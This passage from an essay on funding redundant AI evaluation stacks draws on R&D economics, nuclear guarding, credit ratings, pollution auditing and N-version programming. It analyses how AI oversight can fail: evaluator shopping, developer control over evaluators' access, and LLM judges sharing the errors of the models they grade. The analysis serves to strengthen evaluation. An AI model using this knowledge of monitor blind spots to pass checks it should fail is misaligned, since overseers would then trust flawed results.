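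Nobody can replace an evaluation organisation in ten hours. If replacing one took a year, the surviving evaluator in the six-year example would have about a 15% chance of closing before the replacement was ready. The second provider therefore mostly gives funders time to set up a replacement, and a funder who wants lasting protection needs to be ready to pay for one. The survivor also needs enough staff and access to the right models to take on the extra work, so two fully booked evaluators provide little cover for each other.

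### Parallel attempts at an unsolved problem

Economists have a further argument for duplication, which applies when nobody yet knows which approach will work. If each of n independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 0.30 chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.51 with two attempts and 0.66 with three. The second attempt adds 21 percentage points and the third adds only 15. But if every attempt depends on the same idea, so that they all succeed or fail together, the chance stays at 0.30 however many attempts a funder pays for.

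The same formula applies to teams that each have a 30% chance of finding any given error. But that chance may change when a second team is added. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, criticises earlier work on duplicate agencies for treating their behaviour as fixed, and builds a model in which agencies choose how much effort to make. If two teams each relaxed because the other was also checking, and each found only 16% of errors, together they would find 29%, slightly less than the 30% one careful team would find alone.

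Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, studied the problem for the US Air Force. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, goes through an example from the version that Nelson published in 1961. The Air Force wants a new fighter aircraft, and each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. A prototype has a 40% chance of revealing a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months to complete. Otherwise, the design needs another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force can build several prototypes at once and then complete one of the good designs, if there are any. Nelson's assumptions give these results:

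| Prototypes built at once | Chance of at least one good design | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost if each month's delay costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | $148.0 million |
| 2 | 64% | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
| 3 | 78% | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
| 4 | 87% | $96.5 million | 43.9 months | $140.4 million |

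Developing two prototypes is cheaper and faster than developing one, because the second often saves the Air Force from completing a poor design. When delay itself costs money, three are best. Nelson, as quoted by Scherer, concluded that "we should be wary in damning the wastefulness of independent and competitive efforts".

Scherer objects that Nelson left out the option of building one prototype at a time and starting another only if the last one disappoints. With up to three attempts, this costs $80.4 million on average, less than any of the parallel plans, but takes 65.7 months. On these figures, building one at a time is the best choice if a month's delay costs less than about $0.5 million. In AI safety, delay can matter a lot when a developer is about to release a model. But a funder with no pressing deadline could reasonably wait to see how the first project turns out.

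Nelson thought parallel work made most sense when the technical advance was large, the best approach was very uncertain, and prototypes were cheap compared with the whole system. New kinds of test, such as tests for deception, fit these conditions better than a general-purpose harness does. Inspect already works, so a funder has little need to fund several designs in the hope that one succeeds. Nelson's example also ends with the Air Force choosing one design and dropping the others, so it supports funding several cheap early attempts more than it supports maintaining two finished tools permanently.

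However, Scherer notes that the case for parallel work is stronger when further successes have value of their own. This favours a second stack, because a second working evaluator can still check the first one's results, whereas a second good fighter design may add little once the Air Force has chosen the first.

Too much duplication is also possible. The model in *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* allows for some duplicate research under uncertainty, but competing firms can do more of it than is good for society. Philanthropic funders have different incentives, but if several of them each backed a second harness without consulting the others, they could end up paying for four or five.

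### Finding the people

Some people in AI safety want more organisations mainly because they think existing ones can't grow fast enough to hire all the capable people who apply. If so, a new organisation would take few staff from the old ones, since many of its recruits would otherwise work outside the field. They accept some repetition because a new team can learn by replicating other people's research, then extend it, and later develop its own ideas. They also point out that large organisations are hard to manage, and that damage to an organisation's reputation can affect all its projects.

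This partly answers the worry that a second stack would take engineers from the first. But a surplus of promising researchers doesn't imply a surplus of people who can maintain a secure sandbox and keep up with changes to dozens of models. Inexperienced teams will also make more mistakes, and the first stack's maintainers may have to spend time on disagreements that turn out to be the new team's fault. The argument is therefore stronger for a small replication project than for a new harness that others will depend on.

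The essay *AI safety undervalues founders* suggests another reason the field may have too few organisations. It argues that research jobs often bring higher status, better pay and better access to offices and advisers, so people choose research over founding organisations. If that's right, the absence of a second stack is only weak evidence that nobody needs one.

### Duplicate work and displaced money

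A funder who turns down a second stack because "someone already does this" may mean that it would duplicate existing work or that the grant would replace another funder's money. These are separate problems. The second can arise even with entirely original research if another funder was about to pay for it, and may not arise with an exact copy of a tool if nobody else wants to fund it.

A second stack can be valuable even when the first is fully funded, because spending more on the first doesn't produce an independent result to compare with it. This answers the first objection, but it doesn't show that a particular grant will cause the second stack to be built.

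Even a very good argument for redundancy hardly changes the value of a grant when another funder would almost certainly have paid for the second harness anyway. The funging formula from the previous section, (1 − f) × v + f × n, shows why. Suppose a funder first values a second harness at v = 0.4 per dollar because it looks like a mere copy, then raises this to 1.5 after considering the errors it might reveal. The other funder's next use of the money is worth n = 1.0 in both cases. If the other funder offsets 60% of the grant, the effect per dollar rises from 0.76 to 1.20. If the other funder offsets 95%, it rises only from 0.97 to about 1.03.

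The argument can also raise f, because other funders may find it persuasive too, which makes displacement more likely. But many funders currently avoid duplicates, so a second stack may have few other sources of money and f may be low.

A funder can gauge whether a grant would displace other money by asking other funders whether they considered the project and why they declined. If they liked the team but objected to funding a duplicate, the grant probably displaces little money, and they may have underestimated the project's value. If they thought the team couldn't build a reliable harness, the grant is still unlikely to displace money, but the general case for redundancy doesn't address their concern.

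## The case that more evaluators can lower quality or add risk

Adding an evaluator can change how carefully the existing ones work, how much risk a developer takes, and how easily a developer can find someone to approve its model. The arguments for a second stack are mostly based on the assumption that these things stay the same. The new evaluator also needs access to the model, which creates another opportunity for theft or misuse.

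### Lessons from nuclear guards

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards could make the sites less secure, for three reasons.

One reason more evaluators can add risk is common-mode error, also called common-cause failure. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* explains Sagan's point with aircraft engines. A spare engine helps if another one stops, but it could also catch fire and bring down the plane even if the other engines still work. Likewise, an extra guard at a nuclear site could secretly be working for terrorists.

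AI evaluators can add a similar danger. Testers often need to run a model without its safeguards, such as the filters that block dangerous requests, to learn what it could do for a criminal. Each new tester adds another opportunity for someone to steal or misuse such a model, or for the model to reach systems outside the test. If each tester independently has a 2% chance of a serious breach in a year, the chance of at least one breach is 2% with one tester, about 10% with five and about 18% with ten. The actual figures are unknown, but the risk is real. In 2026, a fault at one testing company affected four AI developers. A tester that uses the model on the developer's own servers probably adds less risk of theft than one that holds a copy.

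Sagan's next reason is social shirking, where people make less effort because they expect others to do the job. The design researcher Don Norman gives the example of NASA's Genesis spacecraft in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004). The spacecraft crashed, apparently because switches were installed upside down, even though more than 100 people had reviewed it. Norman suspects the number of reviewers was part of the problem, though he doesn't show that fewer would have found the mistake. In AI testing, three evaluators might share a set of tasks and each assume the other two had checked the answers. A developer's own team might also stop testing early because outsiders will test the model later.

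The remaining reason is overcompensation, or taking more risk because you feel protected. Norman's example is drivers who go faster once they have seat belts. A developer might release a model sooner, or let it act with less supervision, because three outside groups had tested it. If all three ran much the same tests, the developer would be taking more risk with very little extra protection.

Norman adds that dedicated workers tend to bypass security measures that slow them down, for example by propping open a locked door. Engineers arranging access for five evaluators during a launch might give them all the same password.

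### How strong are these effects?

Sagan's argument shows that extra guards can do harm, but it doesn't show how often they do. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that no public data existed on the strength of the effects, and that Sagan's results depended heavily on his assumptions. In one of Sagan's examples, a single guard is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn tried reducing it by 15% or 5% of its current level instead. If the guards act independently, the formula for parallel attempts in the previous section gives these figures for their combined effectiveness:

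| Guards | Minus 15 points per added guard | Minus 15% per added guard | Minus 5% per added guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Under Sagan's assumption, two guards are best and six are useless. Under Bunn's, the second guard always helps, and a sixth does little harm at worst. Bunn finds his version more plausible because many facilities employ large numbers of guards, which suggests that people with experience don't expect effectiveness to collapse beyond a handful of guards. Under all three assumptions, the second guard adds more than any later one. If evaluators behave at all like guards, shirking is a stronger argument against adding a fifth evaluator than against adding a second.

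Ghaffarzadegan built a computer simulation of Sagan's three mechanisms. Neither shirking nor overcompensation alone reduced security, though shirking wasted money. Security fell when the guard force grew faster than managers' ability to supervise it, because terrorists could then infiltrate it more easily. Shirking made this worse, since managers responded by hiring more guards. When managers expanded supervision along with the guard force, the problem largely disappeared. The simulation uses invented values, so it tests Sagan's reasoning more than what happens at real sites. Still, it suggests that a grant for a new evaluator should cover secure computers and staff vetting as well as the tests.

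Bunn also describes ways extra guards can make each guard more effective. A larger force can require two people for any critical task, which makes it harder for one traitor to cause a disaster. Guards may flee a fight they expect to lose, but they're more likely to stay if there are enough of them to win. An evaluator with an unwelcome finding might also be more willing to publish it if another evaluator had found the same thing.

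In CISAC's *Insider Threats* (2017), a recorded talk at Stanford, Sagan later described his exchange with Bunn as fairly theoretical and said it had made them both realise that good empirical work on insider threats was lacking.

### Evaluator shopping

If a developer chooses and pays its evaluator, it can look for one that is likely to approve its model. This evaluator shopping gives evaluators a reason to be lenient, because a strict one may lose clients to a rival.

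Redundancy can increase risk when developers shop for a favourable evaluation. Suppose each evaluator has a 10% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous model, and their errors are independent. If a developer hires three and publishes only the most favourable report, a dangerous model will be approved about 27% of the time. If all three must approve the model before release, that falls to 0.1%. But requiring all three to approve also blocks more safe models. If each evaluator has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a safe model, at least one of the three will reject it about 27% of the time.

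The AI testing market doesn't yet have strong protections against evaluator shopping. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* draws on interviews with people who test AI systems for companies that use or sell them. It describes a field with no shared rules on conflicts of interest, where many evaluators have commercial ties to companies they might evaluate. Shea Brown, who runs an AI auditing firm, says clients can't really tell which firms are capable of the work. Firms like his might gain from the accreditation scheme he proposes, but the problem seems real, because clients who can't judge a test's quality can still choose by price, speed and whether the result is favourable.

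### What happened when rating agencies gained competitors

Credit ratings are a useful comparison because the company being rated usually pays for the rating. A rating agency grades how likely a company is to repay its debts, and a good grade lets the company borrow more cheaply.

In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) studied US corporate bonds between 1995 and 2006. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) had long dominated the ratings market, but a third agency, Fitch, went from issuing fewer than one in ten ratings in the median industry in 1997 to about a third by 2007. Because Fitch grew faster in some industries than others, Becker and Milbourn could test whether the two older agencies' ratings changed more where Fitch gained more. They adjusted for lasting differences between industries and for changes that affected every industry in the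 same year.

Becker and Milbourn found that the older agencies gave more generous ratings as Fitch's share grew. A 14-percentage-point rise in that share was associated with companies' ratings being 0.19 steps higher on average, equivalent to about one company in five moving up a step, such as from A− to A. When they followed the same companies over time and adjusted for their finances, the effect shrank to about one company in nine and was only weakly significant. For individual bonds, the effect was about one in 17.

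The ratings also became less informative. Where Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P graded as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it graded as safer investments, compared with only 2.2 times where Fitch's share was high. The older agencies' ratings also matched bond prices less closely as competition grew.

Becker and Milbourn favor the explanation that competition reduced each agency's expected future profits, which made a reputation for accuracy less valuable. Mistakes also take a long time to discover, because an agency may rate a bond ten or 20 years before it matures. Becker and Milbourn don't think shopping explains these results, because Moody's and S&P rate almost every public corporate bond in the US, whether or not the company pays, so a company couldn't avoid a bad rating by going to Fitch.

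AI developers have more opportunity to shop for a lenient evaluator than these companies did, because an evaluator can't test an unreleased model without the developer's help. They are more like banks selling complex products such as mortgage-backed securities. Becker and Milbourn note that these sellers could avoid a rating by withholding information. Once a model is public, anyone can test it and contradict a lenient evaluator, but by then the developer has already decided to release it.

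Later evidence on ratings is mixed. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) re-examined Fitch's growth and found no evidence that competition had inflated ratings, after controlling for unobserved differences between industries. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* found that, from 2000 to 2016, S&P and Moody's rated governments higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after another agency, DBRS, did. The concern has also returned in private lending, where critics say that small rating agencies, which are growing in number, may understate the risk of loans that insurers hold (Gilmore, *Insurers and private credit*, 2025).

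### A new competitor with stricter standards

Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips (2012), in *Information Effect of Entry Into Credit Ratings Market*, found that a new competitor can be stricter than the existing agency. They studied ratings of insurers' financial strength, a market that A.M. Best had to itself for decades until S&P entered in the late 1980s. S&P gave full ratings to 25 US property and liability insurers in 1992 and to more than 250 by the end of the 1990s.

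Doherty and colleagues used public data to estimate each insurer's chance of becoming insolvent within a year. They found that an insurer had to be financially stronger to get a given grade from S&P than a similar grade from A.M. Best. The insurers that bought a second rating also tended to be stronger than others with the same A.M. Best grade.

Doherty and colleagues' explanation is that A.M. Best's grades were broad, so a strong insurer could have the same grade as a weaker one. The strong insurer could show that it was better by paying for a stricter rating, which was worth the money because customers cared about the difference. Many brokers, for example, won't recommend an insurer to corporate clients if A.M. Best rates it below A−. Doherty and colleagues also report that A.M. Best responded to S&P's arrival by disclosing more information.

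Insurers paid for these ratings themselves, so payment by the evaluated party doesn't always lead to leniency. Much depends on what the evaluated party's customers want. A developer with unusually good safeguards might pay for a strict test if governments, insurers or large customers would reward it for passing. If these groups only ask whether somebody has tested the model, the developer has little reason to choose a strict evaluator.

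How soon people discover mistakes also matters. Becker and Milbourn mention research that found competition improved the work of stock analysts. Investors, who pay for analysts' forecasts indirectly, soon learn whether a forecast was right. Some AI evaluations get similarly quick feedback. If an evaluator reports that a model can't complete a task, users may prove the report wrong within days of release. But a claim that a model is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe could go untested for years.

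### Dependence on AI companies

Companies can shop among evaluators even when they don't pay them. METR, for example, takes no money from AI companies but still needs access to their models. *How the flagship project of the AI Safety Community ended up helping AI Corporations*, an essay that criticises METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, argues that this access makes evaluators subordinate to the companies they test. Companies decide whether and when an evaluator gets access and what it must keep confidential. METR's chief executive has said that confidentiality agreements covering some of its early work left it without formal permission to warn anyone about what it found. The essay also reports that insiders said they couldn't criticise the companies publicly without losing access, but outsiders can't check this because the insiders aren't named.

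The essay also points out that senior staff at METR and the UK AI Security Institute previously worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. It argues that people with similar backgrounds and friends may worry about the same dangers and choose the same tests. They may also hesitate to criticise a company they hope to work for. If several evaluators share these pressures, they could all soften the same finding, and their agreement would look like independent confirmation.

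Commenters on the essay objected that expertise is scarce and that financial regulators also recruit from the firms they oversee. One said critics should judge evaluators by their work rather than their social ties. This is a fair reply to the claim that evaluators are biased, since shared backgrounds only show that a shared bias is possible. But a funder choosing between two new evaluators might still reasonably prefer the one with fewer ties to the companies. Another commenter thought a competent evaluator from outside this social circle would be very valuable.

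The essay also argues that funders should stop investing in evaluations because this work diverts effort from campaigning for regulation. Its author advises ControlAI, a campaign group, and recommends it as an alternative. Commenters replied that some laws already exist, and that lawmakers can regulate AI more easily if organisations are ready to do the testing. Even if the essay is right about dependence, one alternative to stopping evaluations is to change who chooses and pays the evaluators.

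### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested such a change in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Gujarat, India, required many industrial plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high pollution risked losing the client.

The two-year trial included 473 plants. About half kept the existing system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Technical staff also carried out back-checks at a random sample of plants. In the second year, the researchers began paying auditors more for accurate reports.

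Under the existing system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was 59%. Suspiciously many readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. The plants they audited also cut pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Some audit firms worked under both systems and reported more honestly under the new one, which suggests that incentives were a bigger problem than skill.

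This is the best evidence here that honest checking is possible even in a badly corrupted market. But the trial can't show how much the back-checks contributed, because every plant under the new system also had an auditor who was randomly assigned and centrally paid. Auditors may have become honest because they feared a back-check, because the plant could no longer dismiss them, or both. To separate these effects, the researchers would have needed a group of plants with random assignment and central payment but no back-checks. So a funder can't assume that back-checks alone would work as well.

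The trial also didn't test whether adding auditors helps. It changed how auditors were matched with plants, and the improvement didn't depend on having more auditors to choose from. Applying the result to AI takes some care, because evaluators may disagree about how to measure a model's ability to deceive, whereas a second technician can remeasure a chimney's smoke. Gujarat's plants also faced a regulator with the power to punish them, so an honest report had consequences.

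### When competition improves checking

Competition between evaluators is most likely to help if developers can't choose which results count. One safeguard is to register each evaluation publicly before it begins and publish the result whatever it is. The rule for combining results matters too. Before July 2005, an important bond index used the lower of Moody's and S&P's ratings to decide whether a bond counted as investment grade, according to Becker and Milbourn. It then switched to the middle of three ratings, including Fitch's, so a bond that one of the older agencies had rated junk could now qualify with Fitch's support. A government that accepts approval from any one of several AI evaluators would give developers a much greater incentive to shop for a favorable one.

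Evaluators also need to keep their income and access after they report unwelcome results. Central payment was possible in Gujarat because auditors could visit the plants. An AI evaluator with a guaranteed income would still depend on the developer if the developer could deny it access to the next model. Competing evaluators also need an incentive to be accurate, either from customers who prefer strict evaluators or from back-checks that expose careless ones.

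A philanthropic funder can give evaluators independent income and pay for back-checks, but it can't force a developer to give a strict evaluator access. Before funding a new evaluator, it could ask developers to commit in writing to giving that evaluator access to future models regardless of its earlier findings. If they refuse, the funder may do more good by paying for back-checks on public models, which need much less cooperation from the developer.

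## How often independently built tools fail together

If two tools are each wrong 10% of the time and fail independently, each exposes about nine-tenths of the other's errors. People can test for independence by measuring how often both tools fail on the same input. If one fails on a share p of inputs and the other on a share q, both should fail on a share p × q if their failures are independent. When the real share is higher, the second tool catches fewer of the first one's errors than it would if they failed independently. The classic measurements come from the 1980s, when engineers wanted to know whether separately written versions of a program could make aircraft and nuclear reactors safer.

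### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such versions fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. The tests differed between versions so that they wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million new inputs and compared the results with those of another program that had already been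 through several million tests.

Six of the 27 versions never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. If the versions had failed independently at these rates, more than one would have failed on about 126 inputs. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255 such inputs, about ten times as many. On two of them, eight versions failed.

Copying can't easily explain the shared faults, because those in Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis all appeared at both universities. About half of all the faults involved two or more versions. For example, more than one student checked whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them, but forgot that the angle can be 180 degrees as well as 0. Even the version by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

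Despite the tenfold excess, the published counts imply that when one version failed, another version chosen at random was still right about 98% of the time, compared with 99.95% under independence. One poor version raised that average a lot, because it produced half of all the failures, mostly on inputs where no other version failed. Pairs of versions also differed widely. One Irvine version failed 97 times, and a Virginia version failed on 94 of the same inputs, so the Virginia version would have caught almost none of those errors. The same Virginia version failed on only 2 of the 115 inputs on which another Irvine version failed.

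Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, a leading advocate of N-version programming, rejected the result, as did several of his former students. They argued that the programmers had followed a casual process, that the tests before acceptance were too weak, and that the program was too small for the versions to differ much. In their own experiment, teams had written a flight control program in six languages. The teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of these was identical.

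In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA team had counted identical faults instead of joint failures. Different mistakes in different parts of two programs can still make both fail on the same input. The UCLA specification was 64 pages long and dictated many of the algorithms, which left less room for variety than Knight and Leveson's short specification. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics, John Kelly, later collected the same kind of data on 20 other programs and also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently.

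This is strong evidence against assuming independence. But the excess may be larger or smaller for professional teams writing bigger programs, since all these experiments used students and the longest of the 27 versions had about 1,000 lines.

### Why separate teams fail on the same inputs

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that versions can fail together even when the teams have no contact at all. Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on input x. For any one input, the teams' separate work makes the versions independent, so the chance that two of them both fail is θ(x) × θ(x). Averaging over all inputs gives:

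P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

E is the average over inputs, and Var is the variance, which measures how much θ differs from one input to another. (E[θ])² is how often two versions would fail together if their failures were independent. Variance can't be negative, so on average two versions fail together at least that often, and exactly that often only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose 10% of inputs are hard, with a failure probability θ of 0.41, and the other 90% are easy, with θ = 0.01. The average version fails on 5% of inputs (0.1 × 0.41 + 0.9 × 0.01). If failures were independent, two versions would both fail on 0.25% of inputs, but here they both fail on 1.69% (0.1 × 0.41² + 0.9 × 0.01²). The second version is therefore right in only about 66% of the first one's failures, instead of 95%, because 82% of those failures are on hard inputs, where the second version fails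 41% of the time.

Catching two-thirds of errors is still useful. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes an experiment with professional programmers in which a second version similarly masked about 70% of the first one's failures.

Adding more versions also helps less than it would if they failed independently. In the example, a majority vote of three versions fails on 3.7% of inputs, rather than the 0.7% expected under independence. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's own examples, getting the failure rate below one in a billion takes 17 versions instead of five.

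Voting can increase the chance of error on inputs that most versions get wrong. If 60% of versions fail on an input, a randomly chosen version has a 60% chance of being wrong, while a majority vote of three has about a 65% chance, and this approaches 100% as the number of versions grows. Eckhardt and Lee thought it highly unlikely that a program's inputs would all be either trivial or of this kind. Inputs that defeat most versions may be more common in AI testing, because test designers often look for questions that most models get wrong.

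These calculations treat all joint failures alike, but two tools can fail on the same input in different ways. Mark Joseph, one of the UCLA critics, argued that an N-version system gives a wrong result only if the errors match. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no result has failed too. That applies to a missile defence system, which has to act at once, but an AI evaluator can stop and investigate when its tools disagree. Swedish railways similarly turned the lights red when two signalling programs gave different results.

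When two tools are both wrong, comparing them can still reveal a problem if their answers differ. Two estimates of a model's time horizon can be wrong by different amounts, but two wrong pass/fail verdicts on the same answer are always identical.

### Deliberately different methods

Eckhardt and Lee's formula treats all the teams as drawn from one population, which finds the same inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to teams that use deliberately different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. If θA(x) and θB(x) are the chances that versions built by methods A and B fail on input x, then:

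P(both fail) = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the two methods tend to struggle with the same inputs. It is negative if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and the versions then fail together less often than independence predicts. To continue the example, suppose each method still finds 10% of inputs hard, but not necessarily the same ones:

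| Overlap between the hard inputs | Both versions fail | Second version right when the first fails |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1.69% | 66% |
| Half | 0.89% | 82% |
| None | 0.09% | 98% |
| Independent failures, for comparison | 0.25% | 95% |

The table supports paying for a second stack that uses different methods rather than one that copies the first stack's approach. But Littlewood and colleagues think nobody could currently justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project, because developers seldom know which inputs will be hard for a method. They also point out that the second method may be worse. If B is unreliable enough, it will fail on many of A's hard inputs as well as its own, and two versions built with A would give better protection.

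Keeping teams apart also limits useful communication. Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 airliner because this would have restricted the communication between software and systems engineers that helps them find errors in the requirements. Similarly, two evaluators who never talk can't ask each other what an ambiguous task description means, and some of their disagreements will arise only because they interpreted it differently.

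### Several versions or one good one

The effort spent on a second version could also go into improving the first. The software researcher Les Hatton argued in 1997 that three versions of ordinary quality, combined by majority vote, would be more reliable than one excellent version built with the same effort. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, checked his reasoning against experimental data. In the Knight and Leveson experiment, a single version failed on average 19 times as often as a group of three. Hatton's argument depends on this ratio growing as the versions improve.

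Littlewood and colleagues imitated a better development process by removing the worst versions from the data. The ratio first fell to 7, then rose unevenly to 92 when 12 versions were left. In the NASA data, by contrast, voting helped less when single versions were more reliable. It reduced failures only by a factor of 2 in conditions where a single version failed about 4 times in 100,000, but by a factor of 64 where a single version failed about 6 times in 1,000. Littlewood and colleagues concluded that it is very difficult, if possible at all, to tell in advance which pattern a project will follow.

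The computer scientist Lui Sha disagreed with Hatton more directly. According to the 2009 blog post *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time*, Sha found that a project with limited time and money was almost always better off building one reliable version than three versions.

Hatton and Sha both asked how to build a system that gives the right answer while it runs. AI evaluators also want a second version to reveal errors in the results they already have. The second version doesn't have to be as good as the first, but each error it makes alone will raise a false alarm that somebody has to investigate. In the 66% example, exactly one of the two versions is wrong on 6.6% of inputs, and in half of these cases the alarm is false because the second version is the one that is wrong.

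### What evaluation stacks share

The students at Virginia and Irvine wrote their own code, apart from a number-comparison function that Knight and Leveson supplied. AI evaluation stacks often have more in common. Many use the same public task sets, including any errors in the answer keys. Suppose an evaluator gives the wrong score on 5% of tasks, and two of those five percentage points come from faulty answer keys. A second stack with the same keys can catch at most 60% of the errors, however good its code is.

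Stacks can also share software libraries. Several evaluators run Inspect, and a different harness may use the same packages to call models or isolate programs. If the builders have similar backgrounds, they're also more likely to find the same parts of a problem difficult. Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts joint failures when that happens, even if the builders never meet.

AI coding tools may become another shared source of errors. N-version programming was long mostly a specialist technique for safety-critical systems, partly because each extra version cost about as much as the first. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), another blog post, notes that language models have made programs so much cheaper to write that people are experimenting with many versions again. A second harness may now cost much less, but if the same coding model writes both, it may misread the same line of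 the specification both times.

### Models as judges

The most worrying shared component is probably the language model that grades the answers. Two tools with separate code and tasks will still share errors if they use the same grader, and switching one to another company's model may not fix this.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the mistakes of 349 models on one public collection of benchmark results, 71 on another, and 20 on a résumé task. On one benchmark, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, according to *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer from Australia's Gradient Institute. Two models picking wrong answers at random on a four-option question would agree only a third of the time.

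More accurate models had more similar errors. This is a problem for evaluators, who want the most accurate judges. Some models also had very similar errors for no obvious reason. For example, a model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong.

When many models get a question wrong, they sometimes choose different answers. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with more than 12,000 questions. All 37 models got the same 160 questions wrong. If they had chosen wrong answers at random, about 23% of the models would have chosen the most common wrong answer to each question. The actual share ranged from about 23% to 100%, so comparing the models' answers would reveal some of these failures but miss those where every model chose the same wrong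 answer. The answer key may also be wrong for some of the 160 questions, in which case the models could have been right.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) measured joint failures among 15 leading models, then widened its pool to 67 models from 21 families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 15 leading models were wrong on the same 16 of 480 questions from a mix of benchmarks that such models have nearly mastered, and on the same 6 of 200 questions from MMLU-Pro. No vote among them could have produced the right answer to those questions. Both failure rates are about 3%, though with so few failures the true rate on MMLU-Pro could be anywhere from 1% to 6%.

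The study also found that the average correlation between two models' errors, 0.46 on the mixed questions and 0.38 on MMLU-Pro, was a poor guide to how often all 15 models fail together. A statistical model fitted to the correlations predicted far fewer of these joint failures than actually occurred. The gap remained when the pool included only one model from each provider. Eckhardt and Lee had already doubted in 1985 that a single correlation figure could capture joint failures, because the chance of failing together varies from one input to another. An evaluator who reports only the average correlation between judges may therefore underestimate how often all of them are wrong.

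Majority voting can fail when models make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one model was right on 98.4%. The weaker models probably pulled the vote down, but this would have mattered little if the errors had been independent. Fifteen independent models that were each right 80% of the time would produce a correct majority on more than 99% of questions.

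These benchmark studies measure how well models answer questions, and grading is a different task. A judge given the correct answer may grade well even on a question it couldn't solve. The risk is greater without a reference answer, for example when a judge must decide whether a model's long explanation is honest. If the judge shares a misconception with the model under test, it may accept a wrong answer, and another judge with the same misconception will confirm it. Gradient Institute adds that a judge may favour reasoning in its own style.

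*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), a proposal for checking AI systems with several models, assumes that model judges are likely to fail together if they share a model family, prompt template or set of reference documents, unless data justify a lower estimate. This assumption seems a sensible default. Gradient Institute recommends combining model judges with human review and rule-based checks. That follows Littlewood and Miller's logic, since a program that looks for an exact string makes mistakes for different reasons than a language model does.

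Evaluators can also measure how often two judges fail together by having people carefully grade a random sample of answers and counting those that both judges got wrong. Checking only the answers on which the judges disagree would take less work, but with pass-or-fail grades it would miss every joint error.

Aircraft engineers can't rely on such a test. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify assuming independence for software that has to be extremely reliable, because its failures are too rare to count. An AI judge that errs on a few percent of answers is much easier to study. If two judges had the failure rates in the 66% example, a sample of 500 answers would contain about eight joint errors, compared with one or two if their errors were independent. That difference is large enough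 to detect, provided the human graders don't make the same mistakes as the judges.

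## Which errors a second implementation or analysis has caught

When two stacks give different results, one of them may contain an error, meaning that it does something its builders didn't intend, or both may work as intended but with different settings. The distinction matters to funders because a page of documentation can reveal a difference in settings for less money than a second stack. Evaluators have found many cases of both, often using only saved answers, public code or published data.

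### Three programs for one test

MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. In 2023, users of a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, noticed that Meta's LLaMA-65B scored much lower on the leaderboard than Meta had reported. Hugging Face compared three programs for running the test: the original code from Berkeley, a version from Stanford, and EleutherAI's harness, which the leaderboard used. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) reports that the same model scored 63.7 with the Berkeley code and 48.8 with EleutherAI's.

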